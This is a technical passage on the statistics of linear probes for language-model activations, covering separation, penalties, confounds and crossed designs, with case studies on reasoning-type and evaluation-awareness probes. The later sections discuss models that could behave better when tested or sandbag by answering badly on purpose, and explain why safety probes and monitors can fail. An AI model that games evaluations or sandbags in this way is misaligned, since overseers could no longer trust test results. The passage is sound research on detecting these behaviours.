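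The estimated odds ratio of 160 therefore depends on how much data the developer has as well as how strong the association is. With ten times as many prompts from the same template, the estimate would be about 1,600.

Firth's correction is more useful when separation is an accident of sampling. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) describes a study of bowel preparations in which the colonoscopy succeeded for all 239 patients who took one of the products. Firth's method gave that product a coefficient of 1.95 relative to the reference product, with an interval from −0.01 to 6.8. In the final dataset, the colonoscopy failed for one of the 267 patients on the product, and the coefficient dropped to 1.01, with an interval from −0.62 to 2.64. The early estimate was too high compared with the later one, but its wide interval included the later estimate and already showed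 how uncertain the coefficient was.

Šinkovec and her colleagues also simulated collecting more data until the separation disappeared. In some settings this required on average 11.8 times the original sample, and Firth's method on the original data was more efficient in all but four of 72 settings. The two approaches had similar errors in most settings, so the extra cases brought little benefit. But with 80 cases, 10% of them positive, Firth's method detected an effect only about 5% of the time, however strong the effect was. Small safety datasets with few harmful examples can fall into this range.

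The correction also distorts predicted probabilities when one class is rare. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 5 events among 100 people without a risk factor and 1 among 5 people with it. Maximum likelihood predicts risks of 5% and 20%, which average to the observed 5.71%. The correction in effect adds cases, half of which are events, so the predictions rise to 5.44% and 25% and average 6.38%. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues keep the corrected coefficient and refit only the intercept, which restores the right average. A monitor that reports probabilities of rare misuse would need such an adjustment, but one that only ranks messages would not, because changing the intercept does not change the ranking.

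An analyst can also leave the coefficient infinite and report a one-sided interval for the probability, as Park and colleagues do. Their interval contains every probability that gives the perfectly predicted cases at least a 5% chance of occurring. For the phrase, this means p⁴⁰ ≥ 0.05, so the probability of malice lies between about 93% and 100%. The interval requires no invented cases, but it assumes that future prompts resemble the ones in the table.

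None of this carries over directly to a probe with more dimensions than examples. With 750 prompts and 5,121 coefficients, XᵀWX has rank at most 750, so its determinant is zero whatever the coefficients are, and the logarithm of the determinant is undefined. Firth's result on bias also assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the sample grows. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* tests a rescaled version of the method for settings with many predictors and finds it accurate in large simulations, but presents the result as a conjecture. Probes usually use simpler penalties that directly penalise large weights.

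### Cauchy priors and missing averages

A Bayesian analyst expresses such a cost as a prior, a probability distribution for each coefficient before seeing the data. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, recommended the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Its density at a coefficient w is proportional to

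1/(1 + (w/2.5)²).

Large coefficients are unlikely under this prior, but far less unlikely than under a normal distribution. In the settings Puhr and colleagues list, the analyst first shifts every predictor to a mean of zero, codes binary predictors so that their two values are 1 apart, and scales the others to a standard deviation of 0.5. The intercept gets a wider prior, with a scale of 10 instead of 2.5. For the table of prompts, the most probable coefficient under these settings is about 5.5, an odds ratio of about 250. Firth's method gave an odds ratio of 160 for the same data, and the difference comes entirely from the penalty.

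Gelman and colleagues reported the posterior mode, the most probable value. Many analysts prefer the posterior mean, the average over all values weighted by their probability, but it may not exist under separation. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) proves that with independent Cauchy priors, the mean exists for a coefficient only if its predictor is not a "solitary separator". A solitary separator is a predictor that, used alone and without an intercept, puts no case on the wrong side of zero.

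The phrase, coded 1 when present and 0 when absent, is a solitary separator. As its coefficient w grows with the intercept held fixed, the likelihood levels off at a positive value, so only the prior makes large coefficients less probable. The prior falls like 1/w², which is too slow for the posterior mean to be finite, because the mean requires integrating w times the posterior density, and that product falls only like 1/w.

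Centring the phrase indicator at zero changes this. Its value is now 0.6 for prompts with the phrase and −0.4 for those without it. If w grows alone, the 20 malicious prompts without the phrase get ever lower probabilities of being malicious, and the likelihood falls quickly. The likelihood can stay high only if the intercept grows with w. Because the intercept has its own Cauchy prior, that combination is improbable enough for the posterior mean of w to exist. Ghosh and colleagues give a toy example with the same empty cell and the same outcome. But centring doesn't always help. If a predictor is 1 for every malicious prompt and −1 for every benign one, with equal numbers of each, its mean is already zero and it remains a solitary separator.

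Ghosh and colleagues found that even when the posterior mean exists, Cauchy priors could produce extremely large sampled coefficients and make computation very slow. They suggest priors with lighter tails, such as the normal distribution.

### The L2 penalty used for probes

The L2 (ridge) penalty subtracts λ/2 times the sum of squared weights from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to putting a normal prior centred on zero on the weights. Probe software often sets the penalty's strength, λ, through C = 1/λ, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The intercept is usually not penalised.

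Suppose that a probe has 100 training cases, 50 per class, and one perfect feature with value 1 for every positive case and −1 for every negative one. By symmetry the intercept is zero, and each case gets a score of w in favour of its correct label. The probe maximises

−100 ln(1 + e^−w) − w²/(2C).

Setting the slope to zero gives w(1 + e^w) = 100C, which has a finite solution for every C:

| C | Weight w | Probability given to the correct label | Accuracy |
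|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.36 | 97% | 100% |
| 100 | 7.23 | 99.9% | 100% |

The AUROC is also 1.0 in every row. The data are the same throughout, so the penalty alone explains why some probes give moderate probabilities and others give probabilities near 0 or 1. The number of cases also matters, because 10,000 cases with C = 1 give the same weight as 100 cases with C = 100. A probability of 99.9% from a separated probe is therefore not an estimate of a 0.1% error rate. To get a meaningful probability, a developer has to compare the scores with outcomes on a set of cases that includes some the probe gets wrong.

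The scores also depend on the feature's scale. If its values are a and −a, the score s = aw solves s(1 + e^s) = 100Ca², so dividing the feature by ten has the same effect on the scores as dividing C by 100. With Firth's penalty, rescaling a predictor leaves the predictions unchanged. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020) note in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* that applying the same L2 penalty to all predictors requires putting them on a comparable scale first.

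Researchers often choose C by cross-validation, which can remove the benefit of the penalty. In the example, every held-out case also falls on the correct side, so its log-loss, ln(1 + e^−w), keeps shrinking as the penalty weakens, and cross-validation favours no penalty. Šinkovec and colleagues show that common tuning criteria can do the same under separation, and propose a criterion that minimises the estimated error of the coefficients instead of the predictions. This criterion always selects some penalty, and in their simulations with small samples and many correlated predictors, it could produce smaller coefficient errors than Firth's method.

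Cross-validation is better at choosing a penalty when the separation comes from overfitting than when it comes from a confound. A probe that fits chance patterns in its training cases makes confident mistakes on held-out ones, and a stronger penalty reduces the loss from those mistakes. A confound present in every fold causes no such mistakes, so cross-validation gives no reason to penalise it.

The L1 penalty replaces the squared weights with their absolute values, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, and can set weights to exactly zero. In the example above, the weight becomes ln(100C − 1), which is 4.60 for C = 1 and 9.21 for C = 100. For C = 0.01 the weight is zero, so the probe ignores a perfect feature and can't classify anything. Researchers use this penalty to get probes with few active inputs, which are easier to inspect. However, the penalty favours inputs that can predict the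 label with small weights.

### What training without a penalty does

Many researchers train probes by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most improves the fit. On separated data without a penalty, the weights never converge. With a step size of 0.1 and the average log-loss, each step in the single-feature example adds 0.1/(1 + e^w) to the weight w. The weight is about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. Once the fit is good, training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the weight.

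Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges under complete separation. It approaches the direction that maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest case. This happens because a case with a score of s in favour of its correct label contributes to each step in proportion to 1/(1 + e^s), which is close to e^−s for large s. As the weights grow, the steps therefore come almost entirely from the cases nearest the boundary. Convergence is slow because the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

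Stopping early therefore works like a penalty. After 100 steps the weight is 2.2, the same as an L2 penalty with C = 0.21 would produce, and after 10,000 steps it corresponds to C of about 69. A probe reported as "unregularised" may still have been regularised by the number of steps, and its weights then depend on that number as they would on C.

### When a confound always agrees with the real feature

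A probe can also have two features that each separate the classes perfectly. Suppose the real feature is 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones, and a confound is 2 and −2. A deception dataset could look like this if all of the lies and none of the honest statements were in an informal style, and style changed the activations twice as much as lying did.

The real feature has weight w₁ and the confound has weight w₂. Every training case has a score of w₁ + 2w₂ in favour of its label, so all pairs of weights that give the same score fit equally well. Among these, the L2 penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which makes the weights proportional to the amplitudes, so w₂ = 2w₁. The score is then w₁ + 4w₁ = 5w₁, and the confound supplies 80% of it.

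With 100 cases and C = 1, the weights are 0.93 and 1.87, and the probe assigns a probability of 99% to the correct label in every training case. Any held-out set from the same source gives the same result. When the two features conflict, as in a lie told in a formal style, the score for the correct label is w₁ − 4w₁, or −2.80, so the probe gets every such case wrong with 94% confidence. Later sections describe real probes that score below chance in new settings.

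Changing C doesn't help. With C = 0.01 the probe is only 67% confident in its wrong answers, but it makes the same errors because the confound's share of the score stays at 80%. Early stopping fails for the same reason. Gradient descent from zero keeps the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so the share is 80% after every step. The maximum-margin boundary has the same ratio. The L1 penalty is worse here because a unit of weight on the confound adds twice as much to the score, so the confound gets all the weight and its share rises to 100%. Firth's penalty is undefined because one predictor is exactly twice the other.

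If both features were scaled to the same amplitude, each would supply half the score, and the probe would score conflicting cases at exactly zero. It would no longer favour the confound, but it wouldn't favour the real feature either. To do this scaling, a researcher would first have to know the two features' directions, because a feature in a language model is usually spread over many of the numbers in an activation vector, and scaling each number separately doesn't equalise the features.

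This is also how the L2 penalty reduces overfitting. If an accidental pattern agrees with the labels in training but has a tenth of the real feature's amplitude, it supplies only 1% of the score, so its failure on new cases changes the score little. The penalty suppresses weak patterns and keeps strong ones, which helps when the real feature is the strong one. Penalties therefore keep coefficients finite and can reduce overfitting, but they do not identify the right feature.

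Additional data can do this, provided that the two features sometimes conflict. Suppose the researcher adds one conflicting case of each class, labelled by the real feature. With C = 1, the score of conflicting cases rises from −2.80 to 0.25, just enough for the probe to classify them correctly. With C = 0.01, the score is still about −0.65, because the penalty is too strong for two cases to change the outcome. Without a penalty, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which now puts all the weight on the real feature. A strong penalty can therefore preserve a shortcut that the data already contradict. With a weak penalty, however, two mislabelled cases would have as much influence as two informative ones.

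### Which feature wins in a language model

Researchers don't know the amplitudes of real features, but they can measure which of two features a classifier uses. In one set of experiments, they trained classifiers to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose, and tested them on English code and Spanish prose. Fine-tuning, which trains the language model's own weights to do the classification, produced a classifier that relied on language. It treated Spanish prose like Spanish code, although distinguishing code from prose would have fitted the training data just as well.

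The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They ran each pair in both combinations, for example also training on English code against Spanish prose. They tested two main kinds of classifier, fine-tuned models and linear probes on activations averaged over the whole passage. For each kind, they gave every feature a strength, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicted how firmly the classifier would follow one feature over the other. When they left out a pair and used the rest to predict which feature the classifier would follow, they were correct for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuned models.

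For probes, a feature's strength closely tracked how far it moved the average activation. The two-feature calculation explains why. A strongly penalised probe points roughly along the difference between the two class averages, so its score on a conflicting case depends on the difference between the two features' squared amplitudes, which were 1 and 4 in the example above. The ranking of features was stable across models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between Qwen3-1.7B and four others of up to 32 billion parameters.

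Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This ranking is a problem for safety work, where the property of interest is often one of the weak features and the confound may be language, format or tone. Making the weaker feature more blatant hardly changed the probes, reversing their choice in only one of 663 pairs. Even when every sentence in the deceptive passages was a dramatic lie, the lying was still hard for a probe to pick up over a stronger feature. Stating the intended feature in the prompt often redirected fine-tuned models but had little effect on probes.

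Some of this ranking may depend on the design. Averaging over a passage favours features present in every word, such as language, over a single false claim. Language also became much weaker in the middle layers, although lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stayed near the bottom at every depth. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, harmfulness was stronger relative to the other features. A language model wrote most of the passages on request, and the researchers did not review their code in detail. They estimate about an 80% chance that their overall account is right, but expect at least one of their conclusions to be wrong.

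Their tests with counterexamples partly agree with the calculation. The number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data. The researchers also added an entire third combination, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth. In the language example, with code as the intended feature, this would mean also training on English code and testing on Spanish prose. Adding the third combination moved the classifier towards the intended feature for nearly every pair, and it got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the gap in strength was large, mostly for safety behaviours such as lying. For those features, a researcher can't assume that one kind of counterexample will break the confound, and has to test the combination still missing from training.

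## Probes for the type of reasoning, where label and dataset coincide

Deductive reasoning derives what must follow from given premises, inductive reasoning generalises from examples, and abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of observations. Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe to classify tasks by which of the three they call for, and it made no errors. They concluded that this perfect separation came entirely from the format of the tasks. The probe probably relied on format, but their main test would have given the same result if the probe had relied on the type of reasoning.

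### The study

The researchers took 250 questions from each of three public datasets and labelled every question by the dataset it came from:

| Dataset | Label | Task | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Apply rules and conditions to a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Answer a science question | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | Choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

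The researchers used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, and turned off the reasoning text it can write before answering. They collected activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty (C = 1) at every layer. In five-fold cross-validation, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32.

Every prompt ends with the same words, so the last token has the same embedding in all 750 prompts, and a probe at layer 0 can do no better than chance. Later layers bring in information from earlier tokens, which can be about format as easily as about reasoning, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model works out the type of reasoning as it processes the question.

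A probe for the dataset also scored 100%. This is expected because "deductive" and "LogiQA" label the same 250 prompts, so the two probes solve the same problem. When the researchers dropped αNLI, leaving only the two datasets with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options is not the only difference it could have used.

Sahoo and colleagues have a better argument, which is that their labels are rough. ARC questions may call for a mix of reasoning types, so a probe that tracked the reasoning each question needs should sometimes disagree with the label. The probe never did, which suggests that it tracked the dataset. This is reasonable evidence about the probe, but weak evidence about the model. Even if the model represents the type of reasoning, training a probe on dataset labels would favor other features that fit those labels better.

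### Why regressing out the dataset forces a chance result

The study's main test was a confound regression. The researchers fitted a ridge regression to predict the activations from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

Regressing on the dataset amounts to subtracting each dataset's mean activation. Suppose one number in the activations tracks the type of reasoning perfectly and does not vary with format. It is near 10 for deductive tasks, near 0 for inductive ones and near −10 for abductive ones, with noise of about 1. The dataset means are then 10, 0 and −10. After the regression subtracts them, all three types have a mean of 0 and only the noise is left. The regression would therefore remove an ideal feature for reasoning type as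 completely as it removes a feature for the number of options.

*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves the general result that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one, for any convex loss. This covers logistic regression, whose log-loss is convex. At zero weights, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each class's weights is the size of the class times the gap between its mean and the overall mean. All the gaps are now zero, so zero weights are the best fit. The probe therefore gives every prompt the same label and gets a third of them right.

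A linear probe can't perfectly separate these residuals, however many dimensions they have. If it scored every deductive prompt above zero and every other prompt below it, the two classes' average scores would also lie on opposite sides of zero. But each class's average score is the score of its average activation, and the two average activations are now the same. Cover's count doesn't apply here, because residuals that sum to zero within each class are not in general position.

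Ridge regression doesn't remove the class means completely, because it shrinks its estimates. With a penalty of 1, about 0.4% of each gap would remain, or 0.04 in the example above, which is negligible next to noise of 1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. For example, if three positive cases score −1, −1 and 2 and three negative cases all score 0, both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.33, or 0.67 with the signs reversed.

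*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) advises against removing confounds from the training and test data jointly. Suppose a researcher subtracts each class's mean, computed over all 250 of its prompts, before splitting them into 200 for training and 50 for testing. The residuals of each class sum to zero, so if the training residuals average slightly above zero, the test residuals average four times as far below it. The probe then learns a direction that points the wrong way on the test data, and it can score below chance.

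The regression would push the probe to chance whether it had tracked reasoning or format, so the fall to 33.5% is not evidence for either. Sahoo and colleagues nearly concede this in their limitations section, writing that the dataset variables can explain nearly all the variance and may remove genuine signal along with format. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length.

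That would remove less, but it wouldn't settle the question either. Regressing out the number of options moves the αNLI mean to the midpoint between the LogiQA and ARC means. A three-class linear probe can still separate three groups in a row, and it could do so by topic or by type of reasoning. If deductive tasks need longer answers, response length is a consequence of the type of reasoning, and regressing it out removes part of what the researchers were looking for.

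### Option counts and written answers

Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options predicted the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, which looks like a mistake. They took this as confirmation that the number of options is easy to exploit, but 33.3% is chance, and the accuracy should be about 66.7%. All 250 prompts with two options come from αNLI, so the classifier can label them correctly. The 500 prompts with four options are split equally between the other two labels, so always guessing one of those labels gets another 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750. A classifier scores exactly one third when it gives every prompt the same label, which would happen if, for example, the code stored the same number of options for every prompt. The error doesn't affect the residual analysis, because the dataset already determines the number of options.

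The researchers also classified the model's written answers by type of reasoning. They described each type in a few sentences and assigned each answer to the description with the most similar last-layer activations in the model. The assigned type matched the label in 42.5% of cases. They called this only slightly above the 33.3% expected by chance and concluded that the model uses a largely uniform strategy.

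With 750 answers, the standard error at chance is 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance. By the researchers' criterion, agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its reasoning to the task, but the confound is present here too, so that conclusion isn't safe either. The description of deduction and the LogiQA passages both mention rules and conditions, so an answer that merely repeats a passage may resemble the description.

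### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train classifiers to decode mental states from brain scans. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) evaluates two remedies, confound regression and post hoc counterbalancing. Counterbalancing keeps only a subset of the data in which the confound does not vary with the label. The reasoning data contain no such subset, because every LogiQA question has the same label.

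Counterbalancing is possible for probes that predict whether a model's attempt at a problem will succeed. Published probes of this kind have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, some using only the first four tokens of the model's reasoning. Difficulty is an obvious confound because most attempts at easy problems succeed, so a probe can score well by detecting that a problem is easy, without detecting anything about how the attempt is going.

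*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) measured how well difficulty alone predicts success. It scored each of 192,315 public solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, this rate came from a single other attempt. The score used neither the question nor the reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.873, well within the published range. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by another model, the AUROC was 0.917.

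An AUROC compares pairs of one success and one failure, and some pairs come from the same problem. Bulut therefore splits it into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems),

where λ is the share of pairs from the same problem. Suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy problem and one of ten at a hard one, and a probe's score depends only on the problem. There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a success on the easy problem correctly outranks a failure on the hard one. One pair is the wrong way round, and the 18 pairs from the same problem are ties, which count half. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although within each problem it is exactly 0.5. With only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and no pooled AUROC can show whether a probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

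Bulut then tested a probe on 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. He closely followed a published probe that had scored 0.84 from the fourth token of the reasoning. His version had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it scored 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed at chance within problems at all ten positions he tested, up to token 512. The pooled score fell quickly, to 0.586 by token 16. Bulut attributes this to early activations still carrying information about the question, which fades as the model writes.

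He also trained a new probe after subtracting each problem's mean activation, the same operation that removed the whole signal in the study of reasoning types. Here it removes difficulty but leaves the difference between successes and failures, because both occur within the same problem. The new probe scored 0.490 at token 4 and 0.556 at token 32, so there is a small signal about the attempt. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal at token 4 in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning. Since a within-problem test can detect a signal when one exists, its null result on the other problems is informative.

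These results cover one small model and one subject, and Bulut doesn't claim to overturn any particular published number. Larger models, or activations taken where the model states an intermediate answer, may carry more information about the attempt. If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, he recommends checking whether the probe adds anything to a baseline that uses only the question. For reasoning types, the corresponding baseline is the dataset's name, which already predicts the label perfectly, so a probe can't improve on it. Researchers would need data in which reasoning type and dataset vary separately, such as different reasoning types within LogiQA, or a crossed design like those in the next section.

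### Steering and random directions

Sahoo and colleagues also ran a causal test using steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text and observing whether its behaviour changes. Their vector was the difference between the mean activations of two reasoning types, scaled to a chosen size, rather than the probe's weights, which researchers sometimes use. They added it at layer 32, at every position, on tasks the model had previously got wrong. As a control, they did the same with 20 random vectors of equal size.

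The control is needed because any large push can change an answer. Random directions corrected 31.7% of the tasks on average, close to the rate expected from fresh guesses among four options. The chosen direction corrected 40.0%, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so the p-value is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The researchers take this to show that the geometry has no functional link to reasoning.

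The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. It used at most 15 tasks, so 40.0% corresponds to at most six corrected tasks and 31.7% to fewer than five. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which requires the chosen direction to beat all of them. Even if it truly corrected half of such tasks and the random directions corrected 31.7%, it would beat all 20 only about 29% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent.

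Accuracy is also a poor measure of the type of reasoning, since a model could switch from induction to deduction and still get the answer wrong. In another test, the researchers added two vectors for different reasoning types at once. The output became incoherent in every case, but pairs of random vectors had the same effect, so the combined change was probably too large for the test to reveal anything about direction.

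A failure to steer, even in a large experiment, doesn't show that the model lacks the property. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly detected hallucination in the small model Gemma 2-2B. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for intervening, at an angle of about 83 degrees. In some Llama models, by contrast, a single direction can both detect and control refusal.

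### Does the model need the direction?

Successful steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. Suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal feature exceeds 2, and a researcher finds a direction made up of 0.3 units of refusal and 0.95 units of formality, which is a confound. Adding ten times this direction to a harmless request raises the refusal feature from 0 to 3, so the model refuses. The researcher then projects the direction out of a harmful request with a refusal feature of 3 and no formality, by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The refusal feature falls only to 2.73, so the model still refuses.

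After experiments on refusal and sycophancy in several model families, an independent researcher proposed projecting out a safety monitor's direction as a routine check. All the directions could steer the models, but some failed this check. For refusal in Gemma 2, removing the difference between the class means raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The researcher then corrected the direction by removing the strongest pattern of variation within the classes, where a confound such as formality may appear. Removing the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

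The proposed check compares the original and corrected directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. If it is at least 0.80, the developer uses the original direction, and otherwise the corrected one. The developer then projects out the chosen direction and accepts it only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. In 22 test cells, the check found all 17 directions that worked and raised an alarm for the other five. But the researcher chose the 0.80 threshold after seeing that no cell had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92. The score of 22 out of 22 is therefore itself a perfect separation on the data used to choose the threshold, and the researcher is least confident that the threshold will transfer to other features.

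A more basic objection to projecting out a single direction is that a model can hold the same information in several places, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe*. If an activation is (y, y) and the probe uses the first number, projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can predict y equally well from the second number. Jiang trained small models on simple tasks such as parity, where the model tracks whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones so far. After he removed a probe's direction, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original in every case he checked, for example 0.988 against 0.987. The information was still there, so the size of any drop in the model's performance could not show whether the model needed it.

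Jiang instead trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out. He then removes all these directions from the running model and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random subspace of the same size. On parity and a task about reordering three objects, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 3.9%. In one training run on parity, removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to chance, but the model still solved the task. That is better evidence that a model doesn't need a linear representation at that layer, although it may use a nonlinear one.

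Redundancy also affects tests that remove single features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, to study how a model classifies statements as true or false. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. The probe relied partly on features with little influence on the answer. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that such removals understate a feature's role, because the model can recover the same information from other tokens, and prefers steering in both directions. Steering avoids this problem but can't show that the model needs the feature.

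For the reasoning types, even a perfect necessity test would have the same confound. The directions that distinguish deductive from inductive tasks also distinguish LogiQA from ARC, so removing them removes both kinds of information. A causal test could help only if the two explanations predicted different outcomes. For example, the direction would have something to do with deduction if steering a science question towards LogiQA made the model derive its answer from explicit premises, but it would be about format if the steering made the model refer to a passage that isn't there.

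## Probes for evaluation awareness and the format of the prompt

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability could behave better in a safety test than in real use, or hide a dangerous skill by deliberately answering badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test already suggests that it is one, so some researchers use probes instead. In their data, most test prompts come from benchmarks and most real prompts come from chat logs, so the label coincides with the format. Researchers can vary the two separately by rewriting chat prompts as benchmark questions.

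### The case for evaluation-awareness probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They built their preferred probe from 203 questions that asked the model, in various wordings, whether it was being evaluated. Each question had two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", that differed by a single letter. The researchers balanced which letter stood for which answer, and used the difference between the average activations at the two answer letters as the probe's direction. A strength of this method is that the training data contain no difference between benchmark and chat formats.

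To score a prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results. They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from testing and half from deployment. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Probes trained on their other data had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829. According to Nguyen's poster on the study, at the threshold chosen on SAD, the probe correctly flagged 69% of the testing prompts and wrongly flagged 14% of the deployment prompts.

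The same threshold worked well on several other benchmarks and collections of user requests. In tests for deception, the probe flagged 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario, 94% in a sandbagging test and 81% in a role-playing test, but only 37% in a set of shorter scenarios about lying. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the model represents the difference between testing and deployment, and that it may represent current deception tests as artificial.

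Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how far the AUROC of each model's best layer was from 0.5, and reported that this distance grows with model size as a power law. If so, developers could forecast the evaluation awareness of future models. They excluded the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and cited reports that these models had been trained on benchmark data.

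Both studies used the same 400 prompts to choose the best layer and to report its score, which inflates the result. The measure in the scaling study also counts a probe that ranks prompts backwards as evidence of awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues found that one model's score depended heavily on its chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins.

The format of the SAD prompts is a bigger problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes the testing prompts as synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts as real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated them with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" indicated testing, and words such as "write" and "me" indicated deployment. This classifier had the advantage of training on SAD's labels, so its score doesn't show that word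 counts are better than the probe. But any direction that responds to format can score well on SAD, whatever data it came from.

Nguyen and colleagues took their baselines as evidence that the probe had not simply exploited spurious correlations. But the baselines cover only length and special characters, and the researchers observed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured. The probe also tended to classify real users' mathematics questions as tests. Testing on more datasets does not solve this problem, because benchmarks from different sources share a format that chat logs lack.

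### Crossing context with format

A crossed, or two-by-two, design includes every combination of two properties, so that neither predicts the other. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built one from context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or free-form):

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
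| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | ShareGPT prompts |

MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC tests science, and GSM8K tests arithmetic. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue.

Devbunova first trained a probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions against ordinary ShareGPT prompts. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT prompts 113, so a probe could have used length as a shortcut. To prevent this, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT prompts for each bin. This left 1,076 prompts per class with closely matching lengths. Length matching stops a probe from using length to predict the label, but it doesn't remove other differences between the classes.

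The probes were logistic regressions with an L2 penalty (C = 1) on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at ten layers from 8 to 31. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes at layer 24 classified as evaluation:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT prompts | Rewritten ShareGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ShareGPT prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
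| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by their format in every cell. It flagged almost all of the rewritten prompts as evaluation, even though their content came from training prompts labeled "deployment". The results were nearly the same at the other layers.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, did the rewriting. To test whether a formal tone alone would trigger the probe, Devbunova also had it rewrite the ShareGPT prompts in academic language without benchmark structure. The probe flagged close to 0% of these, so a formal tone was not enough. DeepSeek-V3's general writing style is also unlikely to explain the 94.5%, since it wrote these prompts too.

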